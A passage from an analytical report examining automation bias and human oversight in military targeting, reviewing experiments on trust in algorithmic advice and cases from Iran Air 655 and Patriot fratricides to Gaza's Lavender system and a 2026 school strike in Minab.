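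These percentages are shares of all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. About half the advice was wrong, so the error rates among trials with wrong advice are about twice as high, at 7.8% for cadets (20 of roughly 258) and 18.0% for civilians (143 of roughly 796).

This is why the regression in the same paper gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. It uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the cadets' rate is based on only about 20 mistakes.

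The figures for algorithm aversion are less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 229 trials (44.4%) and civilians in 718 (45.1%). They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The percentages are again shares of all the easier trials with algorithmic advice.

If about half the advice was right, 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. Cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right, so in most of these trials their first answer probably already matched the correct advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it, so they seem to have counted keeping a correct answer as rejecting the advice. The near-equal percentages are therefore weak evidence of how averse either group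 was.

The experiment also did not test errors of omission, a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, if a program fails to mark a school next to the workshop, an officer may not look for one. Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so they never faced a missing warning.

### Does training explain the gap?

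Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education may have helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did. About 14% of cadets answered both quiz questions about it correctly, compared with 0.3% in the original nine-country survey. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among the civilians, the share who agreed was about 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

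But the cadets and civilians differed in other ways. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. They attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody's life or career depended on the answers.

The cadets were also better at the task. Civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Neither knowledge and experience of AI nor trust in it predicted mistakes in the regression, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to what cadets had learned about AI. To test the effect of training, researchers would have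 to give it to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves.

The civilian data came from a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little background in AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. The results fit this expectation. The probability that a participant changed an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

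On this evidence, a short introductory course might make operators rely on a program more, and only deeper training would make them more careful. However, Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so their curve shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. It also compares different people at one time, so it does not show how the same operator's reliance would change during a course.

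Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Responding to the description would be sensible if it were accurate, but in this experiment advisers with either description were right about half the time, so it gave the cadets no information about accuracy. An officer who reads that a contractor has extensively tested a targeting program might likewise follow its advice more often, even if it is no more accurate.

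### Random advice from a robot

People deferred far more in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first involved 135 students at the University of California, Merced, and the second 423 American adults online. Each participant saw pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike can do, then played the operator of an armed drone over 12 destinations.

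At each destination, the participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. It had told participants earlier that it could process images but could make mistakes. The participant could change the identification and then decided whether to fire a missile.

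| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their minds. It made no difference whether students met a life-size robot or saw it projected on a screen. Online, a plain machine that gave its view in a text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid, with reversal rates of 65.1% and 67.9% respectively. This suggests that a targeting program can influence people without a human face or voice.

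Students who reversed an identification had been less confident in it from the start, rating their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Participants were also somewhat less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

The participants' behaviour was more reasonable than it looks from the percentages. If someone is 55% sure that a building contains enemies and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, a report of civilians should lower their estimate to about 23%, so it makes sense to switch. The participants' mistake was overestimating the robot's accuracy. Online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they had no good way to discover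 that the robot was guessing.

Some of these reversals were not strictly automation bias, because the evidence against the robot's advice was no longer on the screen and participants had only an uncertain memory of it. The participants were also not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real target identification. The experiment still shows how readily people accept a confident second opinion when they cannot look again.

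### Israeli personnel and explanations

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found the opposite tendency in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

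This is the largest of the military experiments and the closest to an actual targeting screen. But a preference for human sources does not show that people judge machine advice well. If, to use invented figures, participants approved 80% of badly supported strikes recommended by a human analyst and 70% of equally bad ones recommended by a program, they would trust the program less but still approve most of its mistakes. To rule out automation bias, researchers also have to measure how often people accept machine advice that the available evidence contradicts.

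The result on explanations can also be read in two ways. Showing the source data may have helped participants tell good recommendations from bad ones, or it may only have made them more comfortable with the machine. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, as in the first reading, but a higher approval rate alone would fit either. An officer may find an explanation for the workshop convincing if it lists night-time vans, an intercepted call and an old database entry, although none of these would reveal that a clinic has moved in.

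In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Romeo and Conti (2025) found that the designs that best reduce automation bias make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to understand can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is therefore most useful when it gives the officer something to check.

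Approval rates were also higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's post that cites the paper's tables. If that is right, two officers could see the same recommendation and decide differently for reasons unrelated to the evidence or the software.

### What officers say they trust

Senior officers describe themselves as selective about trusting AI. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws many of its generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). In this conjoint experiment, each officer read nine descriptions of an invented AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The technology's features varied at random between descriptions, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust. Nearly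 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust in AI was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest death toll. Officers trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95% precise if no human could be held accountable for them.

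Lushenko argues that these answers contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The answers do show that officers don't approve of every machine in principle. However, the survey told them how precise each technology was and how many civilians it had killed. An officer reviewing the workshop's nomination as a target must decide before knowing whether anyone innocent will die, and may have no reliable error rate for that type of building. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that officers experience in a crisis.

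Lushenko also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI that would misidentify more targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the West Point cadets' good performance, because that study compared cadets with civilians, while Lushenko compared them with officers who had decades of service. Cadets could be more careful than other people their age but less careful than senior officers.

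### Where the experiments conflict

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Switching to a wrong answer when participants could check it | Cadets 8.3%, civilians 18.2% of trials with wrong advice |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Any change of answer after advice | Most reliance among people with a little AI background |
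| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 online adults | Reversals after random disagreement | 58.3% and 67.3% of disagreements |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Willingness to approve strikes, by source | Less willingness with a machine source; more detail closed the gap |
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior US officers | Stated trust in hypothetical technologies | More trust with precision, human control and fewer civilian deaths |

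Part of the difference between 8.3% and 67.3% comes from how the studies counted trials. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the West Point study's trials with wrong advice include some in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the algorithm agreed. If first answers in those rounds were as accurate as those in practice, cadets followed wrong advice that contradicted them about 10% of the time, and civilians about 35%. Both rates are still much lower than the rates for the robot.

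The most plausible explanation for the rest is that the aircraft was easier to check than the symbol. Participants could compare a wing tip with a guide, but they could not look again at a symbol that had flashed past. Real targeting involves both situations. A pilot can check a tank in the open by looking at it, but cannot see what is under the workshop roof. The robot experiment may therefore be the better warning for buildings, even though its task was artificial.

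The conflicting findings on whether soldiers distrust machines are harder to reconcile. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the source was a machine, but the source made no significant difference for the West Point cadets. The Israeli participants judged strikes that could kill civilians, while the cadets only named aircraft. Higher stakes may make people warier of machines, as Shereshevsky argues from wider research on algorithm aversion. Israelis had also been reading about their own army's targeting software throughout the war in Gaza, which may have affected the participants' answers.

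There is little evidence on time pressure. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answers after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and more hidden features, so the effect of the time limit alone is unknown. The aircraft and robot experiments did not display a probability with each recommendation, so they do not show whether an operator would treat a score of 0.6 more cautiously than one of 0.95, or would mostly notice the word "enemy" next to it.

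### Why a rarely wrong system is harder to supervise

The advice in both the aircraft and the robot experiments was close to random. A military would not keep a program that was wrong half the time, but a more accurate one can be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

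Suppose a careful check of a nomination takes half an hour. If one nomination in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds a mistake after five hours on average. If one in 200 is wrong, it takes 100 hours. After two weeks of finding nothing, the reviewer will be tempted to check less thoroughly, which may even seem responsible when there is a long queue of other work. The reviewer also gets less practice at recognising mistakes.

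This can cancel much of the benefit of a better program. Suppose a program makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and alert reviewers catch 80 of the mistakes, so 20 get through. An improved program makes only a fifth as many mistakes, but reviewers who have come to trust it catch just two of the 20, so 18 get through, almost as many as before.

A short experiment with unreliable advice can't show this effect. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues counted, the average cadet received only about one wrong recommendation from the algorithm. None of the cadets had spent months using a program that was nearly always right. Their 8.3% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of a real program's errors that officers would let through.

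### A person alone and a staff in a hurry

In these experiments and surveys, people answered individually. In a targeting staff, several people handle the same nomination and can influence each other. A sceptical lawyer might catch an error the analyst missed. But if the analyst accepts the program's label and writes it into the target folder in ordinary prose, the commander may take it for a human finding. The Israeli results suggest the commander would then be more willing to approve the strike than if they knew the label came from a machine.

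Orders can also affect an officer's decision more than trust in the machine does. According to press reports that *Black Box Warfare* repeats, Israeli officers approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Another commenter under Schneier's post wonders how this fits with the aversion that the experiment found. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and point to later reporting that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Even if the early reports were right, they would not contradict the experiment, because an officer who distrusts a program may still approve its nominations quickly when a superior wants 100 of them by evening.

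In that case, measuring the officer's trust would not explain the approvals, and making the officer more sceptical might not change them. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior people write standing instructions for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of a bad result lies with them rather than with the operator's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. A realistic test would need a queue of nominations, a deadline, and a superior who asks why approvals have slowed down.

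## What do misidentifications from 1988 to 2024 show?

The best-documented misidentifications happened in different ways. The crew of an American cruiser disregarded correct data in 1988, Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications in 2003, and in Kabul in 2021 people misread drone video without advice from any program. In Gaza, where the evidence is weakest, much of the reported civilian harm would have occurred even if every target had been correctly identified, because commanders had deliberately set limits that allowed it.

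### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed those minutes in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's memories with data tapes from Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar, displays and missiles.

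| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only a Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, three to four miles off its centreline | Veering off into an attack position |

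The mistake began with the Mode II code. The sailor in charge of identification queried the aircraft as it left the runway, but his device picked up replies only from an area that he had to move by hand. He left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. A military aircraft on the ground may have sent the code, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The code matched one that Iranian F-14 fighters had used, so he announced an F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen in front of the captain.

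The petty officer who coordinated tactical information then began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats did not look at the altitude on the console directly in front of him. He later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data meant nothing to him. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling.

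One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two men recognised it as a regular airline flight and remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember being told.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Later accounts often describe the Vincennes incident as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in their study of West Point cadets, citing a 2024 publication by Kahn and others. Lauren Kahn is an author of both the CSET paper and the cadet study, so the study is not independent confirmation of the paper's claim.

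The Navy's investigation does not support the claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that identifying the type remained a matter for human judgement. The ship's radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes.

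Aegis correctly recorded the climb and the absence of a Mode II code, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on these data alone. But the crew had no recommendation to reject. They also trusted one electronic reading too much, the Mode II code on the identification device, which convinced them that the aircraft was an F-14.

The displays made the mistake harder to catch. The large screen could show a track's identity, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. To check the reported descent, Rogers would have had to look away from the gunboat battle to a smaller display. He normally left that display to operators he considered better at reading it. Fogarty and Crowe both recommended studying ways to show altitude on the large screen.

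### Self-defence and the second opinion

Censors removed most of the rules of engagement from the published investigation. The surviving text makes defending the ship the captain's main responsibility. After an Iraqi missile hit another American ship, USS Stark, in May 1987, revised rules emphasised that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had followed the rules and recommended no changes to them.

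An operator had labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast, following an instruction that the censors also removed. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 mistake, Rogers would have had to treat the track as a threat, because nobody had proved otherwise. That reasoning roughly reverses the rule that an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian. A warship may be hard to defend any other way when an aircraft is closing at five or six miles a minute, but this approach requires the people on board the aircraft to prove they are not a threat, when they may not know that anyone is asking them to.

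Rogers also took the aircraft's silence as evidence of hostility, though an airliner was quite likely to stay silent too. The ship had sent repeated warnings on military and civilian emergency channels, but an airliner doesn't normally monitor the military one. The pilot was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers, so Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the civilian one either. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and some addressed an "Iranian F-14".

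Experience may also have misled the crew. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners, out of 150 challenges in all. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. The flight was also 27 minutes late, so the timetable that the identification supervisor checked was little help.

Rogers reported an approaching F-14 to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander, and asked for a second opinion. Less agreed to the engagement but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable data link to check the identification, so his approval rested on the same mistake. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away, partly because his staff had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of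 the threat and deciding to fire.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, given everything else that looked threatening. If Crist was right, a glance at the console might have saved the airliner, whereas Crowe's view implies that the ship would probably have fired anyway and that assuming an unknown aircraft was hostile did more harm than neglecting the data.

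Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information. The defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe had initially told the public, wrongly, that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

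### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. The Patriot system combines a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and missiles. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They queried its transponder, got no reply and fired.

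The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why the computer classified the jet as a missile. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

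The crew had few ways to check the computer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the transponder modes that coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's transponder had lost all power.

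The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if a real missile had been coming.

The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, without approval from a higher headquarters, and complied with the rules of engagement. The British inquiry blamed the rules for not being robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. It listed eight groups of contributory factors, including the classification criteria, crew training and the planning of air routes. US Central Command officials put more weight on the jet's transponder, saying that its failure had led the Patriot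 system to misidentify the aircraft (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different fixes. The British recommendations included a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off. Those measures would have helped this crew, but they would not narrow criteria broad enough to match a descending jet. Transponders will sometimes fail in any long war, and another jet could then be misidentified in the same way.

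### The F/A-18

Ten days after the Tornado shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq. This time a command centre was involved. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

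Central Command's summary found that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and the centre ordered two missiles fired. But the batteries used the same type of equipment, so anything about the jet's flight that misled one could mislead the other. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile, so outsiders can't tell how much of the error came from the software and how much from people's reading of it. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings and disciplined nobody.

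The two shootdowns made up 18% of all Patriot engagements during the main combat phase of the war, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. That implies a total of about 11 engagements, too few to estimate well how often the system would err in another war. The small total does show that Patriot faced few real threats, while the skies were full of friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in January 2005 that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. MIT Technology Review quotes the board describing the operating protocol as "largely automatic". But in some of the incidents, according to CSET, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

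Operators had also lost some of the skills that would have let them object. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied". Telling such a crew to be sceptical would not have given them another way to identify the jet.

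The Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, after decades of experience with Aegis, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that intelligence had linked to another planned attack. The Corolla is one of the most common cars in Kabul. Drone crews followed a white one for about eight hours and watched the driver collect passengers, stop at a building the crews associated with Islamic State, and load containers they took for explosives.

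The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Reporters from The New York Times later concluded from security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues that the containers held water. When Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his home, the strike cell commander authorised a missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

People chose Ahmadi's car, watched the video and interpreted it, without a recommendation from a targeting program. They had far more time than the crews of the Vincennes or the Patriots, but spent much of it collecting observations that fitted an aid worker as well as a bomber. The coalition staff in Mosul had made the same mistake with the Razzo family.

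The military treated the strike as self-defence against an imminent attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended having a separate team question the staff's assumptions before a strike, a measure that the revised American Law of War Manual later classed as an extra precaution.

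General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially called the attack a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its findings, and decided in December not to discipline anyone. The newspaper later obtained military documents showing that, within three hours of the strike, analysts had assessed that at least three children were dead.

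The Kabul strike shows why any error rate for targeting software should be compared with the human error rate. A program that detected people in the courtyard might have saved the family by alerting the staff to the child. A program trained to find suspicious loads might have labelled the water containers as explosives and made the staff even more certain. Whether software would have helped depends on whether it gave the staff information beyond what they already assumed.

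### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is the best-known case of software nominating targets on a large scale. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, reportedly marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using data such as their phone use and contacts.

The Israeli military has publicly described Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly for analysts to examine. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its new system had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

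Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Guardian published an account at the same time, but it drew on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

| Claim | Who made it | Response or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
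| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Abraham's anonymous officers | The military called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | The same officers, citing a manual check of several hundred names | The military has not confirmed the figure |
| Some reviews took about 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man | The same officers | The military said analysts must examine each target independently; Kahn and colleagues think the claim is probably wrong |
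| Commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior one | The same officers | The New York Times reported an order allowing up to 20; the military said it had changed its rules but obeyed the law |

The dispute over what Lavender does may be partly about words. One person might call a database that ranks people by their links to known militants a cross-referencing tool, while another might call it a prediction system. But the military's flat denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit. He described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group based on known members, while stressing that people made the decisions.

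According to Abraham, the manual check behind the reported 10% tested whether people were affiliated with a militant group, which is a looser standard than whether they were lawful targets. His sources said that the data used to train the system had included some civil defence workers and police. If so, the share of civilians among the people marked could have been well above 10%, as in the invented example of the clerks on an armed group's payroll.

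Kahn and colleagues base their doubts about the review times on Elizabeth Dwoskin's reporting in The Washington Post in December 2024. Their explanation is that commanders had set the level of confidence, which would shift attention from the reviewing officer to the people who set the policy. That alone doesn't rule out 20-second reviews, since commanders can choose a confidence level and also allow very short checks. The military's reply doesn't rule them out either, because it describes what its directives require, while the officers described what they had seen and done. Outsiders can't determine how long the reviews took without records of the time spent on each name.

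### Errors and authorised deaths

The evidence on casualty limits is stronger than that on review times, though it also relies heavily on unnamed sources. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had usually needed to conclude that no civilians would be hurt, and could only rarely risk ten or more.

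Such limits can matter much more than misidentification. Suppose a force strikes 100 suspected junior fighters at home, ten of whom are really civilians, and each strike kills three bystanders on average, far below the reported limit. The ten mistaken strikes kill 40 civilians, including the ten wrongly marked as fighters, and the 90 correct ones kill 270. A perfect classifier would prevent the 40 deaths if the force cancelled the mistaken strikes, but about 87% of the civilian deaths would still happen.

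Israel said that its strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, counted at least 126 civilians killed. If Biari was there, Israel had identified its target correctly, and better software for recognising people would not have prevented the civilian deaths. Whether the strike was lawful depends on how much civilian harm the commanders expected and on the military value of killing Biari.

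The 10% error rate, if the officers described it correctly, falls between the two kinds of harm. Nobody intended to attack the wrong man in any particular case. But according to Abraham, the military approved wide use of Lavender's lists after the check had shown that about one name in ten was wrong, so whoever gave that approval accepted the errors as a group.

### Too much trust, too little trust, and permission

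The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of excess trust. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification that they could hardly check, as the army had taught them to do. Automation bias in the strict sense requires available evidence that the machine is wrong, and the crew had very little. The excess trust came mostly from the training, criteria and rules, which other people had written. The F/A-18 shootdown also appears to involve excess trust, both in the other operators' reports and in the equipment, but this is less certain because the first error has not been explained.

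The Vincennes case comes closest to excess distrust of a machine, because the air-warfare adviser believed his colleagues over the altitude on his console. But Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was, so this was not algorithm aversion as the experiments define it. The mistake also began with too much trust in a stray transponder code. In Kabul, no machine made a recommendation, and the staff were too confident in their own interpretation.

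In Gaza, the bystanders killed within the reported limits died under permissive orders that officers followed. The same would be true of people wrongly marked as targets if reviewers spent 20 seconds on each because their superiors had said this was enough. If the orders required a proper check and officers skipped it, those deaths would instead suggest that officers trusted the software too much. The public evidence does not show how many cases were of each kind.

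A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Teaching crews to rely more on their displays might have helped on the Vincennes, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already relied on theirs. Teaching crews to trust their colleagues over the equipment would have made the Vincennes mistake more likely. A second source with different weaknesses could have helped in either case, such as a working link to the wider air picture for the Patriot crew, or someone on the Vincennes whose only job was to read out the recorded altitude. Neither measure would reduce deaths that a commander has already agreed to accept.

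## How did a school in Minab pass as a military target?

An American intelligence record still listed the school as part of a naval base about ten years after a fence had gone up between the two. Officers at US Central Command built a target from that record, and apparently nobody checked it against a recent picture before the attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

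The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is publicly known about the decisions comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on interviews with officials directly involved in the investigation, who described an accumulation of smaller mistakes and said there were limits on what they could share. Earlier, in July, CNN quoted three people familiar with the commanders' decisions. Aydogan (2026) and Straight Arrow News relay CNN's report.

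| Date | What happened | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is still part of the naval compound | Satellite images |
| By 2016 | A fence divides it from the base, and it has its own entrance | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the main targeting database | Anonymous officials |
| Before the first strikes | Commanders approve some targets despite alerts that the records need re-verification | Three anonymous sources |
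| Late February 2026 | The site enters Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and comes out as a recommended first-day target | Anonymous officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawks hit the school | Missile fragments, video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, and press reports of a preliminary US finding |

The death toll is still uncertain. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while CNN, citing Iranian state media, reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. Bloomberg reports two missiles, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, describes three. By that account, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first hit and phoned their parents, and then the second missile struck that room. Someone watching the school might have been able to hold back the later missiles. It is not publicly known whether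 anyone was watching, or whether the crew had programmed all the missiles in advance.

### An outdated record

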